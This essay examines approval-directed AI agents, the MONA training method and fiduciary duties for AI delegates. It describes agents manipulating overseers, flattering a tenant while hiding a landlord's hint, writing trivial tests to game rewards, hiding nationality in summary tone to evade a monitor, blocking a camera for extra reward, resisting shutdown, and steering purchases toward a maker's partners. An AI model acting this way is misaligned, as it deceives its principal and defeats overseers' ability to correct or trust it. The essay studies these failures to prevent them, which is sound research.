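Suppose the tenant oversees her own delegate, which could accept a rent of 1,250 and leave the landlord's hint about 1,150 out of its report. An approval-directed delegate has to predict how she would rate the whole act, including the omission, if she understood the situation and had an afternoon to think about it. She would presumably rate it very low.

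This works only because the delegate predicts the rating she would give if she were informed. If it instead predicted the rating she would give after reading its report, it would flatter her as before.

### What the overseer has to know

In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that an overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. He imagines an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. An overseer with the same evidence, and at least as much time to think, would rate opening A more highly, so the agent can choose as well by predicting her rating as by predicting where the diamond is. Further investigation might show that the diamond is in box B, but the agent can't foresee that result. In the same way, the tenant can oversee her delegate even though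 she will never learn the lowest rent her landlord would accept, because the delegate only needs to predict how she would weigh the landlord's hint.

Christiano thinks this makes acts much easier to judge than outcomes. To judge a whole possible future, which might last for billions of years, people would first have to settle what kind of society they want to live in. Judging an act takes far less reflection, and people could do some of it in practice with the help of AI assistants. He leaves open whether assistants can convey everything a capable agent knows.

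### Three ways to specify the rating

A programmer building the agent needs a way to tell it which rating to predict. Christiano considers three ways, depending on what the underlying system can do.

The easiest case is a system that can estimate the probability of any sentence in natural language. For each available act, the program asks the system how the overseer would rate the act on a scale from 0 to 1 if she understood the current situation and had a few hours to consider it. The programmer can switch to a wiser overseer just by describing her in the question. Such a system was hypothetical in 2014. Current language models will answer a question like this, although they may not predict a particular person very well.

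At the other extreme, the system can handle only exact mathematical statements, such as that a certain algorithm gives a certain output. Someone would then have to define the overseer and her reflection as a computation. Christiano has sketched such definitions but is hesitant about them. He mainly finds it promising that any progress is possible in such a hard case.

The remaining option is to learn from examples. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will observe and how the overseer will rate actions. At each step, it takes the action with the highest predicted rating and records what happens. The overseer can rate any action at any time, including one the agent did not take, and the agent updates its model.

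A clever agent would eventually work out that "approval" just means whatever the overseer later types in. An agent that maximized its total reward would then try to influence what she types. Christiano's agent does not try to, because it only picks the act with the highest predicted rating for the current step. But he mentions that what she types may depend on what the agent does now, so a prediction of her rating can include the act's effect on her. He would not want to use this version where the stakes were high. Even so, in *Abstract approval-direction*, he prefers learning from examples, largely because developers could already build it.

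### Manipulating the overseer

Predicting approval of an act and maximizing future approval can lead an agent to different choices. Suppose an agent will act ten times for a principal who rates each act from 0 to 10. Honest service earns a 7 every time, for a total of 70. The agent could instead use its first act to make her less critical. As she is now, she would rate that act 2, but she would then rate each of the nine later acts 9, for a total of 83. An agent that maximizes total approval would therefore make her less critical, while one that picks the act she would now rate highest would serve her honestly.

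An agent that maximizes the sum of its ratings manipulates its principal, because manipulation earns a total of 83 and honest service only 70. An approval-directed agent compares only the ratings for the first act, 7 for honest service and 2 for manipulation, so it serves her honestly. Once manipulated, she might give even the manipulation a 9, but the agent uses her judgment from before the act.

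In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the alignment researcher Abram Demski compares this with an older solution to a similar problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to predict and maximize its reward, so it has an incentive to "wirehead", or tamper with whatever supplies the reward. Researchers can remove that incentive by having the agent score its plans with its current utility function, which is its formula for how good things are. A plan to rewrite the formula would score high under the new formula, but the agent uses the current one, under which the plan scores low.

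Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. In what he calls the hard problem, the formula measures how much a person likes the result, so the agent can manipulate the person without changing the formula. An approval-directed agent avoids this with the same solution, except that it relies on the present overseer's judgment instead of the present formula. Demski adds that this approach creates new difficulties, chiefly whether anyone can trust a learned model of the overseer and whether the agent can compete with one that plans ahead.

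The "present" overseer is the person as she is each time the agent acts. If the tenant stops liking hard bargaining, her delegate will stop too. This avoids the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues found when a system keeps scoring by what someone originally wanted. But the agent will follow her just as readily if something has changed her for the worse, even if the cause was one of its own earlier acts and she would not have foreseen the effect.

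### The bridge

The agent's choices also depend on how the overseer uses the scale. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows for certain whether it will.

Suppose the principal always gives 1 to the best act and 0 to the others. Crossing is the best act if the bridge is sound, and a detour is best if it is not. With a 1% chance of collapse, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so the agent crosses. It would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%, because the ratings record which act is best but not how much worse the other one is.

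She could instead give ratings that reflect how good or bad each result would be, such as 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse. The expected ratings are then

crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

detour: 0.9

and the agent takes the detour. It would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about 1 in 1,000. Fitting these numbers onto a scale from 0 to 1 does not change the choice, but the detour then gets about 0.999 and a safe crossing gets 1. A row of five stars can't express a difference that small, and neither can a thumbs-up.

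Christiano also suggests rating acts by what the agent knew at the time. With a 1% chance of collapse, the detour was the better choice, so the overseer would rate it 1 even if she knew that the bridge was sound. He thinks she should probably use both methods. Both are easier if she understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering, which is a lot to ask of someone who rates a delegate in passing. A principal who gives a thumbs-up whenever a gamble pays off is using a scale close to the one that leads the agent to cross the bridge.

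### The lesser of two abilities

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to it and it predicts that the overseer would agree. Christiano concludes that the less able of the two limits the quality of the agent's decisions. In chess, the agent plays moves that the overseer would think are good, which may not be the moves that win. The tenant's delegate would not make a brilliant opening offer if the tenant could not see its point after an afternoon's thought.

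He proposes several ways to raise the limit. The overseer could judge smaller decisions, such as how a chess program explores possible continuations, and let the final move follow from those. If the agent makes billions of such decisions a second, and the imagined overseer thinks hard about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than she is. An agent could also help her judge a more capable successor, or take over as the successor's overseer. The overseer and the agent would then improve together, as long as the overseer can recognize an improvement.

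The agent also has to make decisions while predicting the overseer's rating, such as which calculation to run. If it made these decisions purely to improve the prediction, it would be pursuing a goal internally. Christiano proposes internal approval-direction, in which the agent takes each internal step because the overseer would rate that step highly.

This could also protect her from her own mistakes. An agent that searches for the highest possible rating may well find harmful acts that she would rate highly because she misunderstands them. An internally approval-directed agent would not look for errors in her ratings, since she would not approve of the search. At some level, the agent's program just executes instructions without predicting approval, but Christiano points out that this is equally true of programs that pursue goals.

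### Mistakes and correction

Christiano expects the design to fail gracefully, meaning a small error in building it would do limited harm. If an apathetic overseer evaluates acts only superficially, the agent will do careless work, and someone will notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who found it would stop the agent from pursuing that goal.

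He allows an exception if the overseer approves of acts that conceal the mistake. That exception may matter more for personal delegates than laziness does. An overseer who would still prefer flattery after careful thought will get an agent that flatters, and neither will treat the flattery as a fault.

The design also makes an agent open to correction. Suppose a user tells an agent to switch off, but the agent believes it could serve her better by continuing to run. An agent that pursues her good as a goal has a reason to resist. An approval-directed agent chooses the act it predicts she would rate more highly, so it shuts down if that is the act she would prefer. *Abstract approval-direction* applies the same reasoning to an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn more about her preferences. Even an agent without great intelligence could predict that she would disapprove,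 so it would reject the plan.

Because the agent defers to the overseer on each new act, programmers need not get everything right at the start. The overseer could approve changes to how the agent reasons or who oversees it. A principal who wanted to replace her delegate could expect its help, as long as it predicted her wishes correctly. The agent behaves cautiously because the overseer would want it to. Christiano concedes that this leaves her to work out how a reasoner should act on doubts about its own reasoning, which the design does not explain.

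### MONA: approval one step at a time

Christiano described a way for an agent to choose actions, but not a tested method for training a model to choose them that way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed and tested a training method based on a closely related idea, called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later.

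In situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the act a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

where r(s, a) is the reward for the current step. Later rewards often count for a little less than immediate ones. MONA replaces the second term, so the agent maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the act improves its prospects. In practice, the researchers cut each complete run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it is not already there, and train the agent as though every step were a separate task.

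Over the tenant's three renewals, persuading her scored 6 in total and bargaining scored 3, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors persuasion. MONA counts only the first renewal's score, which was 0 for persuading and 1 for bargaining, and adds the tenant's own forecast of how useful each act will be. She doesn't want to be persuaded, so her forecast is unlikely to favor persuasion.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward, while under MONA they stop at the current step. The agent can still gain by influencing the approval for that step, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

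### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards in three artificial settings, where they could tell whether an agent was cheating.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the program then earns 0.7 for passing 70% of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts both rewards when training the agent to write tests, so it favors trivial tests, 1.1 to 0.8. MONA counts only the 0.1 for the tests, so it favors neither kind.

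The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cheat. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten copies of the same test, which used a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second setting, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The agent scored 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4.

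An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that score. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never noticed. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor probably did not cause the hiding.

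The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original data, that a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to a network that always cheated, the network unlearned the behavior. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than merely keeping an agent from discovering the trick.

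These tests support the argument about incentives well, since the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead the agent learned to look. They are weaker evidence about realistic delegates, because two of the tasks had only two steps, the third was a toy problem, and the researchers designed all three to make cheating over several steps worthwhile.

### Where the approval comes from

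For MONA to work, approval has to reflect how good a plan seems to the overseer before she sees its results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which approval depended on results. They had a separate, fixed model read each summary and make the decision, then used that decision's score as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed model responded to tone. An overseer who approves an act after seeing how well it turned out can reward a scheme she doesn't understand.

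Under one proposal, the overseer predicts how useful an act will be, assuming that the agent will continue the task. She does not observe what the agent does next. A stricter overseer would approve only of acts that would help her finish the task herself. This would be even safer, but it would rule out plans that she could recognize as good but couldn't carry out herself.

Both grid experiments cited by Heath, an independent researcher, used approval computed from a policy already known to behave well. A real delegate would need approval from people or from a model trained to imitate them. Heath instead used approval from models that had learned from examples to recognize intended behavior and cheating. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

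Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, which seems plausible because the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence that learned approval is safe. To cheat, the agent had to block the camera and push in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, and it could seldom push in even one box.

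### What MONA costs and what it leaves out

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained to maximize total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance.

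The agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do from each position onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert, since at every step it can pick the action from which the expert would do best. Developers can also let the agent learn from rewards a few steps ahead. In the grid task, this tended to improve performance but made cheating more common.

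In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems, because they thought developers could still detect and patch most cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) reports that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes after instructions not to. This makes the problem more pressing, but it does not show that MONA would solve it. MONA removes only the incentive for schemes that take several steps, and an agent can use one common trick, writing a program that contains the expected test answers, in a single step.

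Sycophancy is also a single-step problem, and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve it. The tenant's delegate earns its 9 with the same message that praises her strategy, so ignoring later rewards makes no difference. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with methods that help the overseer do so. The tenant would need to know about the landlord's hint when she judged the message.

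## Objections to approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent needs a predicted rating for every act it considers, and no overseer could check so many predictions. Even a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AI system doing important work might consider billions. The overseer also couldn't read many of these plans, because the agent would represent them in its own terms. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, takes this objection from Demski in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026). The agent therefore has to rely on a learned model of the overseer's ratings, and nobody knows what the agent will do where that model is wrong.

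### Errors in the predictor

An agent that searches for the highest predicted rating tends to find the predictor's mistakes, even without trying to. Suppose that the tenant, on consideration, would rate one honest plan 7 and each of many mediocre plans 5. The predictor rates the honest plan correctly, but its ratings of the mediocre ones have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10 mediocre plans, the most overrated one gets a predicted rating of about 6.5 on average, so the agent usually picks the honest plan. Among 1,000, the most overrated one gets about 8.2, and the agent almost always picks a plan that she would rate 5.

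Christiano proposed internal approval-direction, in which the principal's approval also guides the agent's own reasoning. This would rule out a deliberate search for her errors. But an agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted approval can also favor overrated plans by accident. Internal approval-direction would prevent this only if the principal understood the problem well enough to want the agent to consider fewer plans or distrust surprisingly high predictions. In practice, prediction errors are also unlikely to be random. If the predictor learned from people who like agreement, the most overrated plans would tend to be flattering ones.

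In an exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a system that learns to predict a person might settle on a general rule, such as that she approves of whatever maximizes expected utility, but be wrong about what counts as utility for her. It might then kill her, or do something else irreversible, because that act scored highest under the rule.

Christiano was not persuaded. A human would see that this is an obviously bad prediction of what the principal would approve of, so the disagreement is about how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He thinks it would be fairly easy, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they don't want to die. He also argues that many mistaken models of a person would still predict that she wants the agent to ask her what to do and not to manipulate her. An agent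 that follows both preferences will eventually learn what its model got wrong.

This reply is fairly convincing about large harms but much less so about small ones. A crude model of the tenant is enough to predict that she would object to being killed, but the delegate needs a much better one to predict whether, after an afternoon's thought, she would prefer a blunt message about her unwise demand or a soothing one. A delegate that gets this slightly wrong will flatter her, and it may see no reason to ask which she prefers.

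### Amplification

Putting the overseer's judgment inside the agent also limits the agent to what she can understand. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A model that predicts the present overseer's judgment can't rate this option, because she doesn't know what the phrase means. One of his readers suggested rewarding the agent for explanations the simulated overseer can follow. The agent must have built the new concept from others, which may be easier to understand, and if no explanation works, she can reject the plan.

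Christiano's main answer is amplification, in which earlier versions of the agent help the overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a person H answers a question with help from a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give the improved M back to H so that she can answer harder questions, and repeat the process.

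Suppose the first model can do an hour of a person's work. The person splits each question into three parts, gives each part to a copy of the model, and spends an hour combining the answers. The next model imitates this whole process, so it stands in for 4 hours of human work. The one after that stands in for 13, and after five rounds the figure is 364. If the process continued forever with perfect imitation, the result would be an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". No one in the tree has to understand the whole answer, but people must be able to split any task that is too hard for them into easier ones. Hubinger notes that this would fail if some problems need flashes of insight that the tree can't reproduce.

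Hubinger also assessed a version in which M learns to win Amp(M)'s approval instead of imitating it. This has advantages, since people often recognize a good idea more easily than they produce one, and the model could offer arguments that no human would have thought of. But the tree then contains models at every level that try to win the approval of the people they advise, and he thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree. Each model has an incentive to fool the person it reports to, so it may be more likely to hide facts when she inspects it. It may also produce bad ideas that sound convincing, and if those ideas take a long time to fail, the method will look better than it is.

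One remedy is for the person to rate each answer by how close it is to what she would have done before seeing it. In theory this restores the tree made only of people, but the model then gets no higher rating for an idea better than hers.

Hubinger was reasoning about hypothetical systems. Wen and colleagues later found the effect he feared in small models, which learned to convince evaluators without becoming more accurate. But the evaluators had no AI assistants, so the result does not show whether an amplified overseer would have caught the errors.

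Byrnes rejects the whole approach, which researchers also call iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. He worries that someone will build a superintelligence that kills everyone, and he expects amplified systems to be too weak either to cause that or to prevent it. He thinks they would matter about as much as search engines do. He argues in part that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. In a discussion below *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he adds that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know.

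A reader objected that a language model had probably solved an open problem in mathematics. This is some evidence against a low limit on what language models can do, but it isn't decisive against Byrnes, because developers also train these models by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

Byrnes can reject amplification and keep approval-direction because approval-direction is about whose judgment an agent uses to choose between plans, and amplification is only one way to make that judgment good enough.

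### Pride in being honest

Byrnes thinks that people sometimes already choose between plans in this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked, but while Alex is deciding, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan. This imagined Hugh plays the same role as the predictor in an approval-directed agent, because he judges the plan before it has fooled anyone. Alex might still go ahead if other motives were stronger.

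Byrnes attributes this to what he calls "Approval Reward", a hypothesized part of the brain's reward system. It makes a person feel good when someone she likes or admires thinks well of her, and also when she imagines it. It can therefore reward or punish her for a plan that nobody else knows about. Rewards in AI training, by contrast, usually depend only on behavior. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following a rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, and to deceive her if that helped.

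Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI alignment, replied that imagined approval has no feedback loop to correct it if it drifts away from what is good. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay reported an experience that illustrates the problem. The reader had deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose, and afterward felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people can deliberately change whose approval they imagine.

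Wei Dai also questioned whether people have solved the problem of an overseer who understands too little. He suggested that the cleverest people may choose mathematics over philosophy and long-term strategy because others can check their work in mathematics but not in the other two. If so, people's approval of each other's work has the same limit as the overseer's approval, and the human example does not show how to overcome it.

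Byrnes answered that he was studying human motives for ideas, not proposing a plan, much as the Wright brothers studied birds in flight without copying them. He believes that some people stay true to their self-image when they are sure that nobody will find out, or even when the people they care about most will despise them for it. If even a few people sometimes act this way, a brain can do it, and researchers can try to find out how. If he is right, such a motive exists, but this does not answer Wei Dai's question about what would keep it accurate.

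In a later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma. Suppose an AI system learns about honesty from acts that people label as honest or dishonest. If it keeps learning from new labels as the world changes, it will meet cases where the labels no longer match what people meant by honesty, and it will learn the mistakes. If it stops, its understanding of the world will still change, and the old lessons will lose their meaning. Byrnes leans toward continuing to update, mostly because people already live with that risk.

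Byrnes has also come to doubt that an AI system would become honest by admiring Hugh. Hugh expresses approval every time he approves of the system, but the system may not have been honest every time. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it is more closely tied to Hugh's immediate reaction. Byrnes therefore expects a system that seeks status and will lie to get it. His favorite plan, which he still expects to fail, is to start with a system that hates being confused and hope that it comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

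In Christiano's design, the agent explicitly predicts what the overseer would think on reflection. These objections don't refute that design, but they cast doubt on whether training on an overseer's approval would produce such an agent. Training might instead produce an agent that pursues her visible approval, and the two would behave alike as long as she could see what they were doing.

### Acts that add up

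Even with a perfect predictor, an agent that chooses one act at a time might lead its principal to an outcome she would never have agreed to. Christiano answers in the essay on Arbital that if the overseer is coherent, individual steps she rates highly will lead to overall behavior she approves of.

To see what coherence requires, suppose the tenant's delegate sends her ten kinds of notice, such as those about the landlord's offers and refused repairs. Reading each kind takes time worth 5 a month to her. Any one kind is enough to show whether the delegate is getting her bad deals, and being able to find that out is worth 100 a month to her. The delegate proposes to stop sending the notices, one kind at a time. She gains 5 a month from each of the first nine proposals. With the tenth, she would gain another 5 but lose the 100, so a coherent overseer would rate it −95 and refuse, which leaves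 her 45 a month better off than at the start. If she instead judged every proposal by the rule that one notice fewer makes no difference, she would approve all ten and end up 50 a month worse off, unable to find out whether the delegate was getting her bad deals.

If she rates every step correctly on the same scale, the ratings add up to the difference between where she started and where she finished, so steps that each score above zero can't leave her worse off by that scale. This no longer holds if her scale changes along the way. After months of reading fewer and fewer notices, she may have lost interest and value checking on her delegate at only 3 a month. She would now rate the tenth proposal 5 − 3 = 2, and a delegate that follows her current approval would stop sending the last notice. She would have approved of every step when it was proposed, even though she would have rejected the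 result at the start.

Byrnes discusses a similar worry as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that an AI that respects social norms but also wants a particular future will gradually shift the norms until they permit that future. The optimist replies that a system with foresight would notice what it was doing and object. The pessimist answers that the drift need not be deliberate, since human culture has also drifted with hardly any forethought. Byrnes concludes that this could well happen in practice but the problem is not unsolvable in principle.

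In the tenant's case, foresight would mean asking how she would rate the whole series before it began. This partly conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' advice to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Small steps make it harder to hide a harmful plan in a single act, but they also make any one act less likely to show her where the series is going.

### Christiano's own worries

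Christiano listed several problems himself. He thought the most important open question was whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could realistically be built without parts that pursue their own goals. He was especially worried about developers who treat possible agents as black boxes and search for ones that behave well. An agent that wins the most approval in tests might not seek approval elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success without making them reliably pursue it. In 2014 he thought such a search was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Developers today adjust networks according to their outputs, with limited insight into how the networks produce them. Although this is not a blind search, it makes the worry look more serious now than he expected.

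He also worried about asking what an overseer would say after thinking for a very long time. She might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. He proposed asking instead what she would say after a few hours at her desk under completely normal conditions, and moving to more exotic overseers only gradually.

The programmer might also specify the wrong overseer. If the agent were predicting the approval of some other intelligent being, that being would have reason to approve of acts that looked reasonable to the person in charge, who would otherwise notice the error and fix it. Christiano thinks a botched description of a person is unlikely to pick out another intelligent overseer and would probably fail harmlessly. He is less confident about agents that learn from examples, because somebody else might enter the ratings. The agent might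 change its behavior as soon as it expected those ratings, and in the worst case that change could give the intruder the chance to enter them.

He is least worried that the agent will fail to predict approval at all. He expects simple misunderstandings to produce an agent that does very little, and he thinks the overseer can prevent deeper misunderstandings by approving of the agent's decision to consult her.

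### When the overseer is an ordinary person

A laboratory can pay specialists to oversee an agent and give those specialists tools and time. The tenant might spend ten minutes a week overseeing her delegate. If it makes 200 decisions a week, she has three seconds for each. If it consults her only about the four it is least sure of, she has two and a half minutes for each, which may be enough. But it won't consult her about decisions where it is confident and wrong.

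Errors in predicting the principal's approval are probably the most serious problem for a personal delegate. One person provides too few ratings to train a good predictor, so most of the data would have to come from other people. The delegate would then tend to predict what a typical user would approve of, and would be least accurate for principals with unusual values.

The danger of a wrong overseer is also greater here because the company that runs the delegate decides whose approval it predicts, and could choose the wrong overseer deliberately. If the company gave some weight to its own preferences, such as for sponsored products, it would have a strong incentive to favor acts that look reasonable to the customer.

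Few of the overseer's decisions involve unknown physics, but her limited understanding still matters because she may know little about ordinary subjects such as tenancy law or pensions. A second AI system could explain a proposal to her. This would be a modest form of amplification, so Byrnes's doubt that amplified systems could ever be powerful enough would hardly matter. Hubinger's concern about convincing ideas that take a long time to fail would still be very relevant, because a bad pension plan might look fine for thirty years.

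The principal is also badly placed to notice the cumulative effect of her delegate's acts, since she may keep the same delegate for years and nobody else reviews what it has done. A delegate that valued the truth for its own sake might warn her, but she might not want to keep it, and she could easily switch to one that lets the matter drop. Byrnes observes that people don't generally find it kind or helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement.

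## Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care as a standard

Lawyers, doctors and estate agents also have clients who dislike criticism and could take their business elsewhere. But the law treats many people who act for others as fiduciaries, who must use their discretion for the other person's benefit and can be liable even if the client was happy with their service. Several legal scholars want to apply this standard to the companies that supply AI delegates.

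### Why the law imposes these duties

People often hire an agent for skills that they lack, so they can't check the agent's work properly. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that this leaves the principal exposed. She could watch the agent constantly or write instructions for every contingency, but then she would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

A dishonest agent can exploit gaps in the instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills her for $10,000 and keeps the difference. She gets her widgets at the price she expected, and her instructions didn't prohibit what he did. The duty of loyalty forbids it anyway, so she doesn't have to think of it in advance.

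Fiduciary law works mainly through deterrence. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who compare it to punishing bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. A principal can inspect less if the agent expects a heavy penalty for any betrayal that is discovered. This is why occasional inspections were enough in the CUDA example.

### What a fiduciary owes

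The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006, summarizes the American common law on people who agree to act on a principal's behalf and under her control. It is not binding, but lawyers widely accept it as authoritative. An agent's main duties under it are:

- Loyalty: he must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. He may not use his position to profit from a third party, help the other side in a transaction, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for other purposes.
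- Care: he must show the skill and diligence that similar agents normally show, and more if he claims special expertise.
- Obedience: he must follow lawful instructions and stay within his authority. If the instructions are unclear, he has to infer reasonably what she wants, and sometimes he has to ask.
- Candor: he must be honest with her and make a reasonable effort to tell her facts that she would want to know or that matter to his work for her.

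These duties leave the agent room for judgment. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal tells her agent to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The postal service charges $75 and a private courier $95. If the mail has been unreliable lately, choosing the courier would probably be reasonable. An agent who spent $150 might have to pay the extra $50 himself. An agent does not breach the duty of care merely by getting a bad result, because a careful agent can still be unlucky.

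### Satisfaction and consent

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as her agent taking a commission from the seller. Under the Restatement, her consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith, disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly with her. A client who is satisfied because she doesn't know about the commission has not consented to it.

An agent can breach the duty of loyalty even if the principal loses nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade stocks, which is a breach whether or not the client suffers harm. In the English case *Andrews v Ramsay* (1903), estate agents had secretly accepted £20 from the buyer of their client's property. The judge said, in words Kolt cites, that a principal "is entitled to have an honest agent", and the court ordered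 the agents to repay the £50 commission that the client had let them keep.

A rating records how a principal feels about what she has seen. She can give a 9 without knowing the material facts, so a high rating doesn't show that she gave informed consent. Neither does confirming a purchase if she can't see the offers the agent rejected.

Companies may nevertheless try to limit fiduciary duties by relying on thin consent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, warns that parties can narrow these duties by contract, and that courts generally uphold this if the principal agrees. Users of large platforms routinely agree to terms they have no power to negotiate. A provider could also make users approve an agent's actions afterward, so that a harmful result looks like the user's own decision. Some human professions, such as talent agents in California, have statutory duties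 that a contract can't remove, but most fields in which AI agents work have no such statute.

### The shopping agent that paid $450

Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn that she overpaid by $25, and the agent appears helpful and harmless because the price was within her limit.

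Whether a $450 purchase breaches a duty depends on why the agent made it. The table shows how the ordinary duties of a human agent apply to several possible reasons.

| Why the agent paid $450 | Duty at stake |
|---|---|
| It missed the $425 offer | Care, if a competent agent would have found it |
| Its maker has a deal with the seller that the user doesn't know about | Loyalty and candor |
| Its maker has the same deal, but the user knew about it and about the $425 offer when she agreed | None, because her consent was informed |
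| Its developer trained it to favor sellers that oppose animal cruelty | Loyalty, unless she would want to pay for this |
| She had asked for fast delivery, which only this seller offered | None, because it followed her instructions |

She would get the same item at the same price in every case, so she might give the disloyal purchase the same rating as the others.

A company can create such a conflict by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which most users never see. Riedl and Desai point to OpenAI's February 2025 specification, which required models to follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. In one of its examples of acceptable behavior, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe its own company's similar products. This is normal for an assistant that represents a seller, but it would be disloyal in an agent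 shopping for the user.

Amazon's "Alexa for Shopping", which Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss, is a real example of this incentive. The agent draws on a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or Amazon's advertising relationships against the customer's interests. The brief does not show that the agent steers anyone, but a customer would struggle to find out if it did.

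### Whether flattery is a breach

If nobody paid the tenant's delegate or its maker for the lease at 1,250, the delegate gained only a rating of 9 by praising the tenant and leaving out the landlord's hint about 1,150.

If a human agent had done the same, his clearest breach would be leaving out the hint. The hint mattered to the negotiation and she would have wanted to know about it, so he failed in his duty of candor. He probably also failed in his duty of care, since a competent negotiator who heard the hint would have tried for 1,150. Her rating of 9 doesn't excuse either failure, because she didn't know about the hint when she gave it.

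The praise is harder to classify. Kolt considers the duty of honesty highly pertinent because AI agents can already withhold information strategically and act sycophantically. The delegate would breach that duty if it told the tenant that a demand was wise despite having good evidence that it was unwise. A compliment on her patience that affected no decision would probably not justify a lawsuit.

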